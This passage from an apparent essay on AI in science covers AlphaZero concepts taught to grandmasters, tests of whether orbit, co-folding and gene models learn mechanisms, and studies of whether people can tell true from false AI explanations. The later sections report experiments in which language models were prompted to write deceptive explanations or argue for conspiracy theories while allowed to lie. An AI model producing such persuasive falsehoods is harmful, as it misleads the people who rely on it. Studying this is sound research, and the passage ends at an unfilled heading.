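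*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments* argues that code readable by both people and machines makes AI discoveries easier to understand and generalise. The code shows people the pattern, but perhaps not why it works. Similarly, a child can follow a short rule for filling in a magic square of any odd size without seeing why the rows all have the same sum. Still, the pattern gives a physicist something definite to prove, which a single odd-looking setup doesn't.

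The approach suits designs that come in families. Krenn also worked on *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which concerns instruments that measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light that has travelled along different paths. The later paper lists such detectors, along with microscopes and new molecules, among the designs its method could produce, but it isn't obvious what the family of detectors would be. Physicists build very few large detectors, each for particular signals, so a recipe would have to work across a range of, say, arm lengths or wave frequencies. The enzyme blocker poses the same problem. A rule that produced good blockers for a whole class of related enzymes would be very informative, but the chemists need only one blocker.

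Krenn expects that physicists will soon have computer solutions they can't understand. He calls this unacceptable, since the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles, according to a 72news.ru report on MIT Technology Review's excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. Still, he hopes for tools that break a baffling solution into manageable pieces, and thinks neural networks may turn out to be those tools, though the pieces would need checking too.

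### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Sometimes a system works but nobody has a compact model of what it does. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts nevertheless appeared in its network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

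1. They selected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably involve something that the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with inferior lines that it had considered.
3. They looked for a concept in the network's activations, the numbers it computes inside itself for each position. They represented the concept as a list of weights v that satisfies

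   v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

   at each step, where z⁺ holds the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along an inferior one. Of the lists that satisfy this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, to leave out anything irrelevant.
4. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if this training helped, and discarded 97.6% of the candidates.
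5. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the list of weights better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The researchers then gave four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, puzzles based on some of the survivors. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

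| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then brought it back. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, and in one continuation White could give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster, who called the idea clever, found none of AlphaZero's plans for this concept in the first round and two out of four in the last.

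Another concept involved giving up material in return for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected it in a final-round one, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept.

The improvement is encouraging but small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The last round used different puzzles, and Schut and colleagues accept that difficulty may have varied. They compared the weaker program with a copy trained on random positions, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Strong players already study the lines that chess programs suggest, and Asimov Press's *The Legibility Problem* credits this with making today's top grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation. Some of the improvement may have come from this kind of practice rather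 than the particular concepts.

A model that can be run lets a sceptic check whether a concept plays a part in the network's choices. When researchers added the weights for familiar human concepts to AlphaZero's activations, it solved more puzzles on the matching theme. If a supposed concept were only a story about the network, adding it should not improve play in the positions where it applies. A written explanation can't be tested this way. A sceptic can also give people new problems to test whether the teaching worked.

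But the result is not an explanation in the ordinary sense. Schut and colleagues say their concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, and the grandmasters learned from examples.

### Where there is no winner to consult

The chess study could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct answers because game results show that it plays far better than any person. The chemists could apply the same method to the network that gave their molecule a score of 0.94, by extracting a concept, studying molecules that exemplify it, and practising until their choices matched the network's. But if the network favours molecules that resemble famous drugs, the chemists would have learned its bias. The weights would be faithful to the network and the chemists would pass the final test, but neither result would show that the molecules work.

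Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with solving problems if they can't explain the method to colleagues. 72news.ru reports that her own work in 2018 showed that popular tools for interpreting networks failed to explain them. She then gave up trying to describe a whole network and decided to pass on at least part of what it had learned. She admits that this may not help researchers who use complex scientific networks.

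A simulator can have the same weakness. A network can predict planetary orbits accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics, and a readable formula can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham gave successful quantitative accounts of how light passes through materials, although their theories of vision were wrong. Running such a model again only confirms that the calculation is repeatable, so somebody has to test it under conditions that its builders didn't use.

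Checking is easy in some fields and hard in others. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly and at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The physicist Matthew Schwartz makes a similar point about science in general in NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. He also admits that he can judge the AI model Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. A program that anyone can read may therefore get little scrutiny if few of its readers know the subject.

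There may also be no compact model to ask for, as Winsberg argued of protein folding. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economist Noah Smith suggests that materials science and biology may hold other patterns that are stable and useful but too complex to write down in a few lines. He gives the example of language, which engineers built systems to use without writing down simple laws for it. Shalyt and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that AI systems might share mathematics with each other that they can't explain to people, so insisting on human understanding would slow discovery. They answer that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute. That is reasonable to require of a proposed law of physics, but a protein designer could fairly ask why it should apply to every molecule.

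Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* suggests that reasoning is enough in fields with plenty of theory, and that elsewhere people need models that learn directly from data. A single design can involve both cases. Nobody can write a short equation for how the chemists' enzyme folds, so the chemists may have to rely on a network for its shape. But the enzyme's speed in the presence of a blocker often follows a short equation, so they can reasonably ask for that equation and then test whether it still holds when they add more raw material.

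## Do accurate predictors fail where a mechanism would have warned?

If understanding a mechanism protects people from surprises, some accurate systems should fail where knowing the mechanism would have led people to expect trouble. Researchers have found such failures in studies of planetary orbits, drug binding and gene activity. They have also found cases where the model built on a mechanism did worse.

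### Planets without gravity

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions without knowing why the paths have that shape. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts planets' positions accurately also learns Newton's law.

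1. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
2. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each next position. On solar systems it had not seen, it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet had not moved.
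3. They trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's answers at the other points were poor.
4. They repeated this for the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated solar systems, and ran symbolic regression on five samples of the network's answers to find the formula that fitted each one best.

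Newton's formula is F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three did not contain the distance, so under those three a planet twice as far from its star would feel the same pull. Vafa and colleagues also ran the search on a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search returned Newton's law all five times.

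Symbolic regression finds some formula for any set of numbers, so the odd formulas show only that the network's answers follow no simple law. The simple method also had the advantage of starting with the masses. A small planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. After that, only the distance matters, because doubling it cuts the force to a quarter, but the network still got the forces wrong.

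As a reliabilist could point out, the network never failed at predicting positions, the task it was built for. But many scientists hope that a network trained on one task will have learned something they can use for another.

The study also included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor too.

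Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially given each bin an unrelated random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were no more similar than those for distant ones. Training only partly fixed this, and a network that represents distances poorly cannot work out gravity. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from growing. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and measured how well they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal numbers, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

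| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When given 100 positions, the network in effect fitted an ellipse and followed it, but when given two, it worked with forces. The ellipse-fitting version predicted more accurately because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would have chosen the version without the mechanism.

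Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one. The network therefore found the mechanism with help from people who already knew it. It also helped that every planet in their data orbited the same star, because two positions are not enough when stars differ in mass, as they did in the earlier study.

The difference would matter if conditions changed. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed and would leave. Anyone with Newton's law can calculate this, but a network that continued the old circle would soon be wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model with the mechanism would do better in unfamiliar conditions.

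### Did AlphaFold learn any physics?

Researchers could recognise Newton's law in a network because they already knew it. They have no compact law of protein folding to look for in AlphaFold, so they have had to look for indirect signs.

Most proteins settle into a shape with the lowest energy, and an energy function is a formula or program that gives the energy of any shape. According to the survey *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that AlphaFold can learn a highly accurate energy function, and that it finds a low-energy shape with the help of evolutionary information from an alignment of related proteins. On this account, AlphaFold contains some real physics, because it uses the alignment to find roughly where to look and the learned energy function to pick the best shape.

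Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared the folding pathways that eight structure predictors, including AlphaFold 2, generate with experimental data on how real proteins fold. The pathways contained some information about folding, but they predicted the experimental results less well than a trivial classifier that ignored the sequence and used features such as chain length.

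Both findings could be right, because an energy function that correctly ranks nearly finished shapes may be wrong about half-folded ones. One of the eight programs, Rosetta, is an older one that scores shapes with an explicit energy formula. Outeiral and colleagues report their result for the group as a whole, so having such a formula was apparently not enough to predict the folding route correctly.

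AlphaFold predicted the normal folded shape for mutated versions of Gbeta1, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it has a good energy function. A possible defense is that AlphaFold only compares folded shapes with one another. The normal shape might then still be the best of them, even if the mutated chain is more stable unfolded.

### A molecule in a ruined pocket

AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs do co-folding, which means predicting the shape of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it. The chemists might use one to see how their molecule sits in the enzyme. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these programs by damaging the place where the small molecule binds.

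Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP, and some of them are positively charged, which helps hold the negatively charged ATP in place. All four programs placed the ATP correctly in the normal enzyme, and AlphaFold 3 was only 0.2 ångströms off. The researchers then changed all eleven amino acids in three ways and compared the programs' predictions with a physics simulation that estimates how much of the time the ATP stays bound.

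| Change to the eleven amino acids | Time bound in the simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| All replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | ATP at or near the pocket, and still entirely inside it in two programs |
| Each replaced with one of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

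The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP is also bound for much of the simulation. The other two changes are more convincing. Several predicted structures even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The CDK2 structure was in the training data of all four programs, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, bound to a drug-like molecule in a structure absent from that data. Three programs kept the molecule in place through all three changes. The fourth had not placed it correctly even in the normal enzyme.

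They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 known complexes. In more than half of those it had originally predicted correctly, it still put the molecule in the same position after the pocket was destroyed. The program's confidence score was little help in spotting these errors. Among complexes with a score above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% with the pocket intact, and still placed it there in 42% to 52% after the changes.

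Some responses seemed to follow the chemistry but did not. In one test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. One program, Chai-1, moved the glucose out after the first methyl group. In simulation, however, the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. Another program, Boltz-1, left the glucose close to its original site even after every position had a methyl group.

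Masters and colleagues suggest that these failures arise because most of the programs search databases for related proteins, as AlphaFold 2 does. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the network receives almost the same input and gives almost the same answer. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* similarly found that the accuracy of such programs correlates strongly with how similar a complex is to the training data.

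Nobody made the altered proteins, so the study compared the predictions with a simulation and chemical reasoning rather than laboratory measurements. The programs also have to put the molecule somewhere, so they cannot answer that it doesn't bind. Even with these limits, the chemists should not expect a co-folding program to detect resistance caused by a single amino acid change in the pocket, which is much smaller than any change in these tests.

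### A sum that beat seven networks

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Doing this for every gene, let alone every pair, would cost too much. Many groups have therefore built neural networks to predict the results.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on data from a line of cancer cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. They gave the models the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and asked them to predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. For comparison they used a formula that needs no training:

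activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

The activities are logarithms. If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A turned up and 7 with B turned up, the formula predicts 8 with both turned up. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

The sum cannot represent two genes that interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Biologists would most like help with those cases, but they are rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities, or about 4%. A measure that averages over everything therefore gives a model little reward for finding them, so they also scored the models on interactions alone. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. (That baseline finds some interactions by accident, because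 it always predicts less change than the sum does.)

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the models on genes that were not in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a careless mistake less likely. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

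Other groups have reported similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, describes a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. *VCBench* (2026) tested nine newer models, and simple reference methods remained competitive.

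*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) helps explain how the models could have looked so good. Every model it tested closely matched overall gene activity after a change, but did much worse at predicting the difference the change made. Most genes hardly respond when one gene is altered, so a model that more or less repeats the untreated cell scores well on overall activity.

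Some recent results favour learned models. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a new model that beat several simple methods, though the sum remained competitive. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that large pretrained models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and describes the question as undecided.

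Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best overall using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what biologists know about each gene's function. Another random forest, which used features from a large pretrained network, came second. This is some evidence that recorded biological knowledge helps, but GEARS, a deep network that uses the same catalogue, did worse.

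Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a fault in a common way of scoring these models. Many models predict one average cell, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic comes out about 7.6 times too large. A predicted shift with a statistic of 0.5, which is no evidence of a real effect, would become 3.8, which looks like strong evidence. On one measure, the best method changed in 87% of comparisons depending on how many genes the researchers counted, partly because of the copying. More tests of that kind would not have shown which model to trust.

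Predicting effects is also different from identifying causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models designed to predict the effects of a change performed close to chance when they had to work backwards from a changed cell to the gene responsible. Drug developers usually need to work in this direction, because they know what a diseased cell looks like and want to find the gene to target.

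### When the model with the mechanism does worse

A mechanism-based model is only as good as its account of the mechanism, which is often simplified. AutoDock Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, scores positions with an approximate formula for the physical forces. When both programs are given the pocket's location, Vina finds the right position about 60% of the time and AlphaFold 3 more than 93%, according to figures that Masters and colleagues cite. Some of the gap may come from overlap between AlphaFold 3's training data and such tests, which *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* mentions as a continuing concern. Still, a chemist with an ordinary protein and an ordinary molecule would usually do better with AlphaFold 3, even though Masters and colleagues showed that its predictions can ignore the physics.

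*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that GEARS predicted the effects of genetic changes with smaller errors than a model that first infers which genes regulate which others and then follows a change through that network. The regulatory model had the more explicit mechanism, but its mechanism was inferred from data, and a poorly inferred mechanism can be worse than none. In later tests, GEARS did not consistently beat a simple average.

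Shalyt and colleagues report that in weather forecasting and fluid simulation, learned models often outperform traditional programs that solve the physical equations, even though the learned models don't represent those equations explicitly. The traditional programs have the right mechanism but can't solve the equations exactly, so they divide the air into blocks and approximate what happens inside each one.

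According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025), learned models still fail to extrapolate from smooth to turbulent flow, and from the present climate to a future one. A forecaster can rely on a learned model's past accuracy because tomorrow's weather resembles weather in the records, but there are no such records for a climate with much more carbon dioxide.

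Testing a predictor on past cases can also give a false alarm. Studies of known complexes suggested that AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than experimental ones for predicting how small molecules bind. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for new molecules using each kind of structure found about the same number, of about the same quality. One possible reason is that AlphaFold 2's structures show other shapes that the protein really takes, which fit different molecules.

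### What would have caught the failures

In each of these failures, the predictor scored well without needing the mechanism. The orbit network could continue a curve, the co-folding programs could recognise a protein family, and the gene models could stay close to the average. Vafa and colleagues found a small, clear example with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. But one network had kept only the information it needed for this task. When the researchers trained it to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong, though its wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one.

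People who knew the mechanism designed two of the three tests. Vafa and colleagues asked for forces because Newton's law is about forces. Masters and colleagues replaced charged amino acids because they knew that charge helps to hold ATP in place. But it was the tests that exposed the failures, and someone with enough data could have found them without the theory. For example, a laboratory could make many altered versions of an enzyme, measure which still bind ATP, and compare the results with a program's predictions. That would take far more work than choosing eleven amino acids by chemical reasoning, but it might also reveal problems that the reasoning missed.

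The gene models are different, because the sum that beat them contains no mechanism. Knowing more biology would not have exposed the problem, and a fluent account of how the two genes affect each other might have made it harder to notice. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues only had to compare the networks' predictions with the result of adding two numbers and subtracting a third.

A supplied explanation would have helped most with the altered pockets. Suppose a co-folding program had to name the amino acids that hold the ATP. In the normal enzyme there are eleven, including a positively charged lysine at position 33, which Masters and colleagues replaced with glycine in their first test. If the program still named the lysine, anyone could spot the mistake in a minute by comparing its answer with the sequence. The mistake would be much harder to see if the program gave only the position of the ATP.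 But a program that named the new amino acids correctly might still be wrong about whether they hold the ATP.

Requiring an explanation would therefore have caught some of these failures with little effort, but wider tests could have caught all of them. Somebody has to think of the right tests, though. Knowing a mechanism can lead researchers to a good test, as it did for the enzyme pockets, or to a misleading one, as it did when cardiologists took the suppression of extra heartbeats as a sign that their drugs worked.

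The chemists could run two checks on their model without any theory of how it works. They could test whether it ranks molecules better than a simple measure of similarity to known antibiotics. If the model takes the enzyme's sequence as an input, they could also enter a version with mutations that destroy the pocket the molecule is supposed to block. If the score stays at 0.94, it does not depend on that pocket.

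## Can reviewers tell a true explanation from a false one?

A stated reason can expose a mistake quickly if someone notices the error. For example, a co-folding program might name an amino acid that is no longer in the protein. Critics who say an explanation only shifts the need for trust from the design to the explanation expect people to miss such errors often, because a false explanation can be as convincing as a true one. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary people judging headlines, factual claims or puzzles, and in one small study on medical experts judging drug predictions.

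### False explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false.

1. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true).
2. They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time. For 300 of them the verdict came with an explanation. The other 289 saw only "This is true" or "This is false".
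3. They could then change their rating.

GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete "This is false because..." or "This is true because...", regardless of whether the headline was true. They kept the better explanations and checked the truth and logic of each one themselves.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased both effects by a little under half, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

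Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a false one.

For false headlines, false explanations were less effective when they were illogical, meaning that they would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. These left belief 0.35 points lower than the logical ones did, which is about as much as an explanation had added. For true headlines there was no clear difference. In chemistry, an illogical explanation might be "The molecule blocks the enzyme because the bacterium cannot live without it". A careful reader can reject that without knowing any chemistry. But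 "The molecule blocks the enzyme because it fills the pocket where the raw material goes" is logical, and only a measurement can show whether the molecule does fill the pocket.

Labelling explanations as true or false can be difficult even for the people running the experiment. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists some of the trivia items that another group of participants judged. It marks the statement that the black box in a plane is black as true, with an "honest" explanation that the box is matte black and a "deceptive" one that it is bright orange to make it easier to see after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the two labels are reversed. The headline results do not depend on this item.

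Newer models can also argue convincingly for either side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several leading models. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against it. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments.

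These participants had little way of checking what they read. Chemists would know more about an enzyme than most people know about a conspiracy theory, but they couldn't look up a new molecule's mechanism.

### Agreeing with right and wrong answers

A good judge of explanations should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used claims that people had written, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool others, such as the true claim "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons". Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims, half of them true.

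The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had received relevant Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The other three groups saw the claims with the passages, with both the passages and the explanation, or with two ChatGPT explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

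| What the readers saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 1.7 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.5 |

The likelihood ratios are calculated from the two columns before them. Each claim is either true or false, so a reader who was wrong where ChatGPT was wrong gave the same answer as ChatGPT. Readers who saw the explanation therefore agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. Groups that never saw ChatGPT's answer could still agree with it by chance or through their own reasoning, and the ratio for readers who saw only the claim was 1.2. Agreement from a reader who had seen the explanation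 was therefore hardly better evidence that ChatGPT was right than agreement from a reader who had seen only the claim. These ratios are rough because each group had 16 people.

In the earlier invented example, where 20 of 1,000 candidate molecules work, the reviewers had a ratio of 3 and had 312 molecules left to test. If they judged only as well as Si and colleagues' readers, they would accept about 17 of the working molecules and 637 of the failures. That would leave about 654 molecules to test, of which one in 38 would work.

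Overall, readers with an explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those with the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claims. They needed about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for readers with the passages. But this result depends on how often the AI system is right. Compared with the passages, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 where ChatGPT was wrong. At those rates, readers are more accurate with an explanation than with the passages only if the system is right more than 19/(8 + 19), or about 70%, of the time. Current models are probably right more often than that about facts in Wikipedia, but a model that proposes new drugs may be wrong about most of its candidates.

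Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in a cemetery in the Bronx.

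### When the AI system is no better than the reader

Si and colleagues' readers were right about 74% of the claims and ChatGPT about 78%, so the readers would have done slightly better by copying it every time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI system alone scored 87%, and people with the system's help scored about 75%. An explanation can raise accuracy in an experiment like this just by getting people to accept the AI's answer more often.

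Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, so that people could not do better just by accepting its answers. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the system's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

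The system helped people in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the system alone 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence 89%. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further, and people who saw one scored 88% on beer reviews. People with explanations did better where the system was right and worse where it was wrong, so the net change was close to zero. Explanations written by experts did no better.

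Book reviews were a partial exception. Participants coped best with false explanations there, and they could spot most of the system's mistakes without help. Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 5% on the items the system got wrong. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and several wrote that they stopped listening to the system after seeing it fail.

The chemists' score of 0.94 is also a kind of confidence score. If about 94% of molecules with that score work, this experiment gives no reason to expect that adding an explanation would improve decisions. If not, the chemists' time would probably be better spent checking the score against past results than reading the explanation.

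### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers when checking them takes too much effort. This would explain many of the disappointing results, since checking an explanation of the answer to a reading question, for example, takes about as much work as answering the question.

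Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. For each maze, an AI system suggested one of four possible exits, and it was deliberately wrong in one maze out of five. In some versions it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighting did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted wrong exits less often with the highlighting, because following a coloured line is far less work than solving the maze.

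People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than directions in words such as "left, up, right, up". In a separate study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for a correct one.

The maze results are good evidence that careless acceptance can be avoided, but the researchers designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible mistake. A false explanation of a drug can also contain one, such as naming an amino acid that the enzyme doesn't have, citing a paper that reports the opposite, or requiring a molecule to fit into a space that is too small for it. But often a false explanation agrees with everything anyone has written down, so reviewers have no such mistake to find.

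In the Wikipedia experiment, readers who saw explanations for both sides were right about 56% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 35% for readers of the single explanation. Proposals for debate between AI systems also rely on showing both sides. But these readers were less accurate where ChatGPT was right, at 73% instead of 87%, because they had a persuasive case for the wrong answer too. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when it argued for the claim, and ranked him fifth when it argued against it. Anyone who did not know the rankings had to choose between two confident paragraphs that gave the same number of wins.

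The passages worked about as well overall as the two-sided explanations and didn't depend on ChatGPT, but they took longer to read. Showing ChatGPT's explanation alongside the passages raised accuracy from 79% to 87% when the explanation was right and lowered it from 54% to 43% when it was wrong, although groups of 16 are too small to be sure of either change. People may still rely on the explanation even when they have the evidence in front of them.

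One response is to make people think before they see the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) proposed doing this with "cognitive forcing functions", such as a compulsory wait. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these reduced over-reliance, but people also relied less on the system's correct advice, and they performed best with the versions of the system that they liked and trusted least. A laboratory might therefore choose badly if it picked its tools by asking chemists which explanations they found most helpful.

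Access to sources would help the chemists check the parts of an explanation that somebody has already measured. For example, they can use a published structure to check whether a certain amino acid sits in the enzyme's pocket. They can't look up whether the new molecule binds to that amino acid, because nobody has made the molecule, and the most important claim in an explanation is often one that has no source.

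### Doctors and pharmacists judging drug predictions

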